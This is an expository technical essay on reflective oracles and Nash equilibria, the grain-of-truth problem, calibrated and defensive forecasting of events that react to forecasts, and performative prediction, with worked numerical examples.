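In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is stable, since whoever is about to lose would switch. Game theorists resolve this by letting players randomise. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

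Fallenstein and colleagues build players that never toss a coin. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player also has an auxiliary program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the two actions. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns.

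In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so the first player's E outputs 1 with probability q. The first player chooses heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse in response to the first, so the only consistent probabilities are 1/2 for both. The randomness in their play comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

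In general, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its two conditions for the queries the players make. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it.

A game with several equilibria therefore has no outcome until we specify the oracle. Suppose two friends must choose between two restaurants without talking. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both go to the better restaurant, 0.5 if both go to the worse one, and 0 if they go to different ones. There are three equilibria:

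| Chance that each goes to the better restaurant | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last equilibrium, each friend expects a payoff of 1/3 from either restaurant, so neither has a reason to prefer one. They miss each other 4/9 of the time and do worse on average than if they always went to the worse restaurant. Both an oracle that produces this outcome and one that always sends them to the better restaurant meet the two conditions. Choosing between the equilibria requires a further rule, as does choosing between the unexploitable prices of a self-fulfilling sentence.

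It also matters that both friends use the same oracle. If one friend's oracle selected the first equilibrium and the other's selected the second, they would go to different restaurants, even though each had correctly followed the answer they received.

Researchers can also use games to find oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries about programs that ask only those queries, and only a limited number of times. They then construct a game in which one player chooses the answer to each query. Answering 0 to (M, p) gives a payoff of p, and answering 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. Extra players supply the independent answers that M receives when it calls the oracle. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds suitable answers to the queries.

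### Approaching an oracle by computation

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a defiant program could use it to calculate the probability that the oracle would answer 1 about the defiant program itself, then output 0 if this probability was high and 1 if it was low. Such a program contains no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong. The defiant program M couldn't do this because it received only a single random answer, not the probability behind it.

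A reflective oracle can be computed in a weaker sense. A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can output a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) construct a limit-computable reflective oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their algorithm works from an ordered list of all queries. At stage k, it gives approximate answers to the first k queries, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each program for k steps to check whether any answer already breaks a condition. It then looks for a compatible set of answers for stage k + 1, and revises earlier answers if there is none. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm revises it finitely often, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

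Programs that may never halt need a slightly different definition. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever otherwise. The oracle may treat it as a program that outputs 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, because the remaining 0.2 can be divided between the two outputs in any way. Even so, reflective oracles can't be used to decide in general whether programs halt. Leike and colleagues prove this by showing that a program that could decide this could also compute the limit-computable oracle's answers and do the opposite.

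### Players who have to learn about each other

The players in matching pennies knew each other's code, but in most games people have to learn how others behave by watching them. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and starts by giving some probability to what the others actually do. They called this last condition a "grain of truth".

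The condition is hard to satisfy because the players are reasoning about each other. A player's best response to its beliefs about the opponent may not be among the strategies it considers possible. If so, an opponent who reasons the same way will play a strategy that the player has ruled out. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

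One small example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. This is no longer true if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move.

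A reflective oracle provides a much larger class, consisting of every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all ordinary computable strategies. The class also includes best responses, because a program can use the oracle to compare the expected payoffs of two actions, as in matching pennies. The comparison works even if the opponents are making the same kind of comparison about the player.

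*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this class to give the first full proof that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions can hold for a rich set of strategies, which the 2016 paper had suggested but not proved. The theorem covers repeated games in which players know their own payoffs, see each other's moves, and start with beliefs that give nonzero probability to every strategy in the class. With probability 1, their play eventually becomes and stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

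Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once in games like matching pennies. One condition is roughly that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only chooses actions that the randomising strategy plays with more than some fixed probability. The oracle's class fails this condition because of a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. This strategy therefore differs from every deterministic strategy in at least one round. When the list reaches the strategy's own program, the oracle answers at random, as it did for M.

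Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. Rational players in matching pennies randomise only if they value both actions exactly equally, which has probability zero if a small random real number is added to each payoff. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their payoffs must be computable, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through its treatment of programs that don't halt, and can make the two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but convergence then depends on the oracle keeping the values exactly equal.

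Players who don't know the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always chooses heads. The first player wins two of every three rounds, and both could do better. But each believes that deviating from their routine would very probably lead to a payoff of zero forever, so neither experiments. Garrabrant's program never went left for the same reason.

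*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis about the game and the other players at random, weighted by their current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response tends to 1, even if they didn't initially know that other players existed. Some limit-computable strategies have this property. Players may still have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise.

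All these results assume that the players share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Reflective oracles can differ greatly because they may assign any probabilities to programs that never halt. As a result, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

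### Consistency compared with resistance to traders

Reflective oracles and logical inductors give similar results, even though an oracle's answers have to be consistent while a logical inductor's prices must not be exploitable by traders. The table compares both, along with the reflection principle, for an outcome that happens when its probability is below 0.8 and one that happens when its probability is at least 0.5. For the oracle, these are the outcomes of programs that reverse or copy its answers at those thresholds.

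| Construction | Defiant outcome, threshold 0.8 | Copying outcome, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection principle | 0.8 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Reflective oracle | 0.8 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Logical inductor | tends to 0.8 | can tend to 0 or 1, and perhaps stay near 0.5 |

Probabilities obtained from a reflective oracle are also non-exploitable, even though they aren't required to be. Tickets on M outputting 1 cost 50 cents, and M outputs 1 half the time. A bettor can call the oracle too, but the answers are independent of the one M receives, so they don't help. Even a bettor who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 1/2, as Alice's bookie did, breaks even on average. But a bettor who could see the answer M received would win every time.

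The oracle avoids Alice's problem by limiting how the world can react, whereas logical induction limits how the traders can react. Alice's boss responded to her exact credence, but M responds only to a random answer. If a program makes a limited number of calls to the oracle, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the probabilities of the oracle's answers, so it changes continuously with them. An oracle therefore doesn't show what Alice should believe when her boss can read her credence exactly, because no program that consults the oracle could act as that boss.

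A reflective oracle is right about every query at once, including single cases such as M. Because it immediately gives the correct answer about a remote digit of π, it can't represent the uncertainty that a reasoner with limited time would reasonably have about that digit. A logical inductor can, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

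## Calibrated forecasts for a public that defies them

A program that consults a reflective oracle receives a single random answer, whereas voters and investors can read a published forecast in full and react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority changes economic activity, and with it the outcome it was meant to predict (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Allowing for the reaction doesn't obviously help, because people will react to the revised forecast too. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to go to Dover, realizes that Moriarty will expect this, and considers getting off early, but Moriarty could expect that too.

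Morgenstern later extended the criticism to economic theories that assume perfect foresight, in a 1935 article that *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates in part. People with perfect foresight would have to know how their own actions and everyone else's affect prices, and how their own future behavior will affect what others do.

### When a public forecast can be correct

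Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts and distinguished private predictions, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the likely winner (a "bandwagon" effect) or the likely loser (an "underdog" effect). Both papers used Brouwer's theorem to prove that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and varies continuously with the prediction.

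Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. If newspapers publish a forecast p, a higher p makes the candidate's supporters more complacent, and the chance of winning becomes f(p) = 0.65 − 0.3p. Publishing the private forecast of 0.6 reduces the chance to 0.47, so anyone who sells tickets that pay $1 if the candidate wins, at 60 cents each, makes 13 cents per ticket on average. Publishing 0.47 raises the chance to 0.509. The only forecast that is correct once published is the fixed point, 0.5, since 0.65 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. It is ten percentage points below the correct private forecast.

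Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction already arise in private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a public forecaster also has to know the response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the forecast in the example has only half the expected effect, the response function is 0.625 − 0.15p and the fixed point is about 0.54. Publishing 0.5 then gives the candidate a 55% chance, and a forecaster who doesn't know the response function may never find the correct forecast.

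In Palacio-Vera's own model, where people revise their expectations after each mistaken forecast, this problem is less severe for some groups. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road that they expect to be busy. If a group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public forecast. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private forecast is possible.

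According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some other critics think the conditions of the 1954 theorem rarely hold in real cases, because continuous reaction functions misrepresent how societies work. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy under uncertainty, even one that is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

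A single institution with a fixed rule can violate the continuity condition. For example, a government might prevent a recession whenever the published probability of one is at least 50%, and otherwise do nothing, in which case the recession happens. This is Dawid's jump function, and no public forecast of the recession is correct under it.

### The impossibility of calibration on every sequence

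A forecaster who publishes a forecast every month might hope to be right on average, if not each time. In 1985 the statistician David Oakes showed that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid's comment on the paper gave the simple construction with the jump.

If a recession happens in a month exactly when the forecast for that month is below 50%, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who alternates between 40% and 60% predicts the right number of recessions overall, but a recession follows every 40% forecast and no 60% forecast.

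The outcomes don't have to react to the forecasts for this to happen. Anyone with a copy of the forecaster's program can run it to get each forecast and write down the whole sequence of outcomes in advance. The forecaster still fails on every entry in this fixed list of zeros and ones. More computing power doesn't help, since the argument applies to any rule that turns past outcomes into a definite number.

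### Hiding the draw

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a solution in 1998. Their forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts, waits until the outcome is settled, and then draws one of the forecasts at random using those probabilities. The outcome may depend on the probabilities and on everything that happened before, but not on that draw.

Foster published a procedure a year later that makes it easier to see why this works. The forecaster uses only round values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running error, which is the number of events that happened on days with that forecast minus the number that the forecasts predicted. A positive error means that the value has been too low. The error for 0 can never be negative, and the error for 1 can never be positive. If some value has an error of zero, the forecaster announces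 it. Otherwise, there must be two neighboring values where the lower has been too low and the higher has been too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, giving more weight to the one whose error is closer to zero.

Suppose the running error is +3 for a forecast of 0.4 and −2 for a forecast of 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 2/5 and 0.5 with probability 3/5. We can measure total miscalibration by summing the squared errors, which gives 9 + 4 = 13.

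| Forecast | Total if the event happens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for certain | 16.96 | 10.76 |
| 0.5 for certain | 11.25 | 15.25 |
| Random draw (average) | 13.53 | 13.45 |

An opponent who knows which forecast is coming can choose the outcome that makes the errors worse. When the forecast is drawn at random between two values, both outcomes have almost the same expected effect, because the expected damage at one value nearly cancels the expected improvement at the other. The total still grows, but slowly enough that each running error, divided by the number of days, eventually falls below half the gap between neighboring values. A finer grid makes the remaining error as small as desired.

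The guarantee is weak for forecasts that the forecaster seldom uses. Perdomo and Recht give a bound for a similar method, which calculates a precise forecast and then randomly rounds it up or down. For a million daily forecasts rounded to whole percentages, every running error is at most about 30,000 with 99% probability. If the forecaster says 50% every day, the event must therefore happen on between 47% and 53% of days. But if the forecaster uses all the percentages equally often, each covers only about 10,000 days, and the bound allows any frequency.

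A more basic limitation is that the method doesn't work against the kind of public that worried Morgenstern. It can handle an opponent who has a copy of the program but not its future random numbers. But the government in the recession example waits for the published number before it acts, so it can make any number the forecaster draws wrong by at least 50 points. The forecaster could keep the draw secret until the government had decided, but then nobody could use the forecast to prevent a recession.

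### Restricting the tests

Vovk and colleagues' *defensive forecasting* lets the outcome depend on the announced forecast in any way and restricts the bettor instead. Before each forecast, the bettor announces a continuous function S(p), the number of tickets that she will buy if the forecast is p, with negative numbers for sales. Her profit is S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster responds as follows:

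- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the bettor makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, the forecaster announces 1. The bettor pays a dollar for each ticket, and no ticket is worth more than that.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, the forecaster announces 0. The bettor sells tickets for nothing and can't gain from them.

One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. S(p)(y − p) is therefore never positive. For example, if the bettor announces S(p) = 2 − 5p, the forecast is 0.4.

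The forecaster needs no model of the world because this calculation covers both possible outcomes. In Simon's argument, the forecaster looks for a forecast p at which f(p) − p is zero, so the reaction f has to be continuous and the forecaster has to know it. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster looks for a zero of S, a function the bettor has already announced. The logical induction algorithm's MarketMaker uses the same idea for many sentences at once. *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents a lemma by Takemura that extends the idea to events with more than two outcomes.

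To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster plays against an imaginary bettor who profits from miscalibration. In a simplified version by Vovk and colleagues, S(p) is the sum of the forecaster's past errors (outcome minus forecast), each weighted by how close that forecast was to p, a candidate for the next forecast. If S(p) is positive, forecasts near p have been too low. The forecaster looks for a p at which S(p) is zero.

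We can apply this to an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Let the weight of a past forecast q be exp(−25(p − q)²), so that a forecast 0.1 away from p counts for 78% and one 0.3 away for about 11%. On the first day there are no past errors, so the forecaster can choose any forecast, such as 0.5.

| Day | S(p) | Forecast | Event | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero everywhere | 0.50 | no | −0.50 |
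| 2 | negative everywhere | 0 | yes | +1.00 |
| 3 | zero at 0.28 | 0.28 | yes | +0.72 |
| 4 | zero at 0.42 | 0.42 | yes | +0.58 |
| 5 | zero at 0.56 | 0.56 | no | −0.56 |

Vovk and colleagues point out that the forecasts must approach 0.5 in such a case if the imagined bettor combines tests of every degree of precision. For example, a bettor who stakes 0.5 − p, where p is the forecast, profits at every forecast except the threshold, like the trader who knew how the paradoxical sentence worked. Because her stake is continuous, the forecaster can prevent her from making a steady profit, but only by keeping the average distance between the forecasts and 0.5 close to zero.

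The method also works on ordinary data. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, Vovk and colleagues found its forecasts almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which are roughly the past frequency of ones. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts moved fairly quickly toward 0, and later toward 1 after pausing around 0.5.

### How fast the errors shrink

Perdomo and Recht use simple algebra to show how fast the average error shrinks. If R is the running total of the forecaster's errors and e is the next error, the square of the new total is R² + 2Re + e². The forecaster chooses p so that the middle term is zero or negative whatever happens, and e² is at most 1, so the square grows by at most 1 a day. After T days the total is at most √T in absolute value, so after 10,000 days the average error is at most 1%.

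The same calculation works when the errors are weighted by continuous functions of the forecast. It leads to a guarantee of *smooth calibration*, a standard that Sham Kakade and Foster introduced in 2004. If each forecast has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weight never changes by more than the forecast does, then the weighted total of the errors stays below 2√T. This bound holds with certainty for all such weightings at once and for every sequence of outcomes.

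Sharper tests take more forecasts to satisfy. Suppose a test gives full weight to forecasts up to 0.49 and none to forecasts of 0.5 or more, with the weight falling linearly in between. Perdomo and Recht's general bound on the total weighted error after T forecasts is then about 12√T. That allows an average weighted error of 12 points after 10,000 forecasts and 1.2 points after a million. The bound grows without limit as the slope becomes steeper, so it gives no guarantee for a test whose weight jumps.

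### How the two methods are related

Random draws and continuous tests both smooth out a sharp threshold. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives its theorem about randomised forecasts from its theorem about continuous ones by smoothing the bettor's moves. Suppose a bettor buys one ticket if the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The forecaster picks a central value and, once the outcome is settled, adds a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01. As the central value rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the bettor's average stake falls evenly from +1 to −1. It is zero at 0.5, where she buys half the time and sells half the time. With that central value, she gains an average of half a cent a day whatever the outcome, instead of at least 50 cents.

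The methods differ in what the outcome may react to and in what the forecaster achieves.

| | Hidden random draw | Continuous tests |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome may depend on | the past and the probabilities of the possible forecasts | the past and the exact forecast |
| The forecasts pass | tests that single out any value on the grid | tests with continuous stakes |
| The guarantee holds | with high probability | with certainty |

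Neither column combines an outcome that reacts to the exact forecast with a test that jumps, and Dawid's construction shows that no forecaster can always pass such a test against such an outcome. Tests that jump can therefore be used to grade sealed forecasts, but a forecaster who publishes in advance can only count on passing tests without jumps.

### Finding the fixed point without knowing the reaction

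Defensive forecasting partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection that forecasters would need to know how the public reacts. Suppose that many similar elections take place and the response function is always f(p) = 0.65 − 0.3p. The forecaster doesn't know this, but a bettor does, and she stakes f(p) − p. Each ticket gains f(p) − p on average, so she makes an average of (f(p) − p)² per election. Because her stake varies smoothly with p, the forecaster's guarantee covers her even if the forecaster doesn't know her strategy. The average of (f(p) − p)² must therefore tend to zero, and the forecasts must approach 0.5, where f(p) = p. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) builds on such methods to prove that one can efficiently find calibrated forecasts of social events.

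This way of learning can be slow. Perdomo and Recht's bound allows a typical gap between f(p) and p of about 12 points over 10,000 elections. A forecaster who can list some possible reactions will do better. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, considers "second-guessing" experts, whose advice may depend continuously on the forecaster's next forecast. One such expert might advise, "If you are going to say p, the true probability will be 0.65 − 0.3p." With 100 experts, the forecaster's total squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most 2.3, however many forecasts there are. If one of the 100 has the right response function, the typical gap over 10,000 elections is at most about 1.5 points. Real elections are few, though, and over 20 of them the same bound allows a typical gap of 34 points. Voters may also react to forecasts differently from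 one decade to the next.

If the response function f has several fixed points, the forecasts may approach any of them, as a logical inductor's prices may. If f is discontinuous, the argument fails because f(p) − p is not a permitted stake.

### Wrong every time in a predictable direction

In the recession example, the forecasts approach 50% and pass every continuous test. Yet each forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points, and anyone who knows the government's rule and can read the exact number knows in which direction. A recession is certain after a forecast of 49.99% and impossible after one of 50.01%.

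Vovk and colleagues reply that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision can detect this failure. To such an observer, 49.99% and 50.01% are the same forecast, and recessions follow it half the time. Perdomo and Recht similarly defend the method by arguing that if a forecaster passes a set of tests, we can afterward treat the outcomes, for the purposes of those tests, as if they had come from coins biased to match the forecasts.

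They also show that this helps decision-makers, because someone who always takes the best action for the announced probability will do nearly as well in the long run as if they had always taken the single action that turns out best in hindsight. But their proof requires the consequences of the decision to vary continuously with the forecast, and often they don't. For example, an employer who hires when the forecast is below 50% and waits otherwise will hire before every recession and wait whenever one isn't coming. Always waiting would be right about half the time, but this employer is wrong every month, and no permitted test can detect the error. The employer could avoid this by tossing a coin whenever the forecast was close to 50%, as long as the government didn't react to the coin.

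Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example of a forecast that passes its test without being useful. A forecaster has to name values that will exceed the outcomes 90% of the time. The forecaster can do this without looking at any data, by naming the highest possible value nine times out of ten and the lowest possible value the rest of the time. In Perdomo and Recht's view, the tests define what counts as a good prediction, so the choice of tests needs its own justification.

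In the recession example, limiting the tests to continuous ones is hard to justify. The reply depends on critics being unable to distinguish 49.99% from 50.01%, but the government has to distinguish them to defy the forecast. If the forecaster publishes only whole percentages, everyone can see that recessions follow every 49% and no 50%. If the government reads forecasts as imprecisely as everyone else, it will sometimes misjudge which side of 50% a close forecast is on. The chance of a recession then falls gradually as the forecast rises past 50%, so some forecast close to 50% is correct each time. Outcomes can therefore keep proving a calibrated forecaster wrong only if they depend on finer differences between forecasts than the critics can see.

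## Performative prediction and the calibrated forecast that explains nothing

A forecaster can pass every test of calibration and still have chosen a poor forecast, because a different forecast might have led to outcomes that were better or easier to predict. The record contains only the outcomes that followed the published forecasts, so it gives no direct evidence about the alternatives. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a framework for comparing forecasts by the outcomes they would produce. They designed it for machine learning, where a bank or school might use one statistical model to predict outcomes for thousands of people.

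### Stable and optimal predictors

Let θ be a predictor, a rule that turns what the forecaster knows about a person into a forecast. The *distribution map* D gives, for each predictor θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that people produce when the forecaster uses it. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ, such as its squared error, on data from a distribution D. The *performative risk* of a predictor is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

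PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The framework has two standards for a good predictor:

- θ is *performatively stable* if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

Stability judges the alternatives on the data that θ has produced, while optimality judges each alternative on the data that it would produce itself.

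For a single event and squared error, the predictor is a forecast p, and the event happens with probability f(p). The best forecast for the data that results from p is f(p), so p is stable exactly when f(p) = p. Its performative risk is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). An optimal forecast minimizes this sum, which can require a larger first term in exchange for a smaller second one.

An example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows this trade-off. Their example uses coins, but it works equally well with a school where half the students have good grades and half have poor ones. The school forecasts a chance of graduating of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. Suppose the forecasts encourage or discourage students, so the actual chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

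| Predictor | θ | Forecasts | Actual chances | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The optimal predictor's forecasts are too extreme by almost seven percentage points, but they push the two groups further apart, which makes each student's result easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the loss by fitting the existing data *learning*, and reducing it by changing the outcomes *steering*. If the school moves from the stable predictor to the optimal one, the loss on the existing data rises by 0.0069, but the change in the students' chances then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

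A common response to changing data is *retraining*, or fitting a new predictor to the data that the last one produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. For a single event and squared error, retraining converges if f meets the condition of Banach's theorem.

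Retraining can nevertheless lead to the worst possible forecast, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, each round of retraining closes 40% of the gap to the fixed point, 0.5. The performative risk there is 0.25, higher than at any other forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a risk of 0.2. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the fixed point and its risk are the same, but that risk is now the lowest possible. The fixed point goes from the lowest risk to the highest as the slope passes 1/2, although retraining converges for any slope from 0 up to 1. Miller and colleagues found the same factor of two in a much wider class of problems. They also showed that for some loss functions the gap between the stable predictor and the optimal one can be arbitrarily large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers,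 in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

### Calibration for people who react

Perdomo's 2025 paper on social events concerns predictions that affect people's outcomes but not their *features*, the facts that the forecaster uses to make the prediction. A forecast of heart disease, for example, may change a patient's diet but not their medical history. The predictor may be random: for a person with features x, it draws a forecast p, and the outcome y may depend on x and p in any way. The predictor is *performatively multicalibrated* for a collection C of tests, with tolerance ε, if

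|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over people, forecasts and outcomes. Each test is a betting strategy. The bettor buys c(x, p) tickets at price p on the outcome of a person with features x, and the average is the bettor's profit.

If C contains only the test that always equals 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is the condition Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani studied. Adding tests that select people over 60, or forecasts near 30%, requires the averages to match within those cases too. For yes-or-no outcomes, multicalibration is equivalent to *outcome indistinguishability*, which means that no test in a corresponding collection can distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of coins biased to match the forecasts.

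To find such a predictor, Perdomo starts with an online calibration algorithm, such as the defensive forecasting of Vovk and colleagues. In each round, the algorithm produces a rule for turning features into a forecast, applies it to one person, and observes the outcome. The forecaster keeps all n rules. For each new person, the final predictor picks one of the n rules at random and uses its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test in C is at most

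Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here, Regret(n) is an upper limit on the online algorithm's total error on any test over n rounds, and |C| is the number of tests. The second term accounts for chance variation in the n outcomes. For tests with values between −1 and 1 that vary continuously with the forecast, Regret(n) can be as low as √(n|C|), so the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). With ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 people and 0.012 after a million. No method can improve on this rate in general, because even the error in estimating an ordinary coin's bias shrinks no faster.

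The theorem does not require outcomes to react smoothly to the forecast. Most earlier results in the field assumed that similar predictors produce similar data, which excludes a school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Perdomo can drop this assumption because the online algorithm's guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The theorem does assume that people with the same features and forecast keep reacting in the same way, so that outcomes during the n rounds are a guide to later ones.

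### A test with a jump

The reaction to the forecast may jump, but Perdomo's guarantee for general collections of tests requires each test to vary continuously with the forecast. The requirement matters if, for example, a recession happens exactly when its forecast p is below 1/2, and a test equals 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A recession then follows every forecast below 1/2, so the bettor gains more than 50 cents on each ticket.

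A forecaster can pass this test by never forecasting below 1/2. Recessions then never happen, but the average forecast is at least 1/2, so the forecaster fails the simple test that compares averages. The best compromise is to forecast just below 1/2 a third of the time and exactly 1/2 otherwise, which leaves an error of about 1/6 on both tests. More data can't reduce this error, and neither can a random draw that the government sees before it acts.

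A predictor trained only on continuous tests would pass them all, but it would forecast just below 1/2 about half the time, so its error on the test with the jump would be about 1/4.

### From calibration to stability

Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated predictors are performatively stable under squared error if the outcomes are yes or no. A short calculation shows why. If a rival predictor forecasts h(x) for a person to whom the calibrated predictor gives p, the difference between their squared errors is

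(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (h − p)² − 2(h − p)(y − p).

If the calibrated predictor passes the tests c = h(x) and c = p, the last term averages to zero. The rival's error is then higher by the average of (h − p)², so switching to the rival would not reduce error on this data. Both tests are continuous in p because h depends only on x. Stable predictors therefore exist even for the recession rule, if they are allowed to be random.

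The proof covers only rivals that don't know which forecast the predictor drew. In the recession case, any rival that always makes the same forecast has an error of at least about 0.25. A rival that forecast 1 whenever the drawn forecast was below 1/2, and 0 otherwise, would have no error. Stability excludes this rival, just as continuity excludes the bettor who switches at 1/2.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the result to any algorithm with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss ends up at most negligibly higher than that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. If a forecaster runs such an algorithm and then chooses at random among all the predictors it has used, the mixture is close to stable. This holds for many loss functions and however people react, even if they change their features.

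In the recession case, retraining on only the latest month gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, all completely wrong. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 and then announces the share of all past months that had a recession forecasts 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. A random choice among these forecasts becomes more and more stable, although no single forecast is stable. Even when a single stable predictor exists, finding it can be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once the data respond slightly too strongly to guarantee that retraining converges, finding a stable predictor is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

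### The worst forecast that passes

In the recession case, the stable mixture is also close to optimal, because every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 and so has a squared error of at least 0.25. In other cases, it is close to the worst choice. Perdomo's example is an event with no features whose probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is a fixed point, but a predictor can announce 0.5 half the time and a slightly higher 0.5 + α the other half. The event is one percentage point more likely than forecast when the predictor announces 0.5, and one point less likely when it announces 0.5 + α. The profit from a test c is therefore 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)). For every continuous test, this profit tends to zero as α shrinks.

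The calibrated predictor's squared error is about 0.25, so it explains none of the variance in the outcomes. Someone who forecast 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01. The highest error of any single forecast is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51, which is about 0.0001 more than the calibrated predictor's error.

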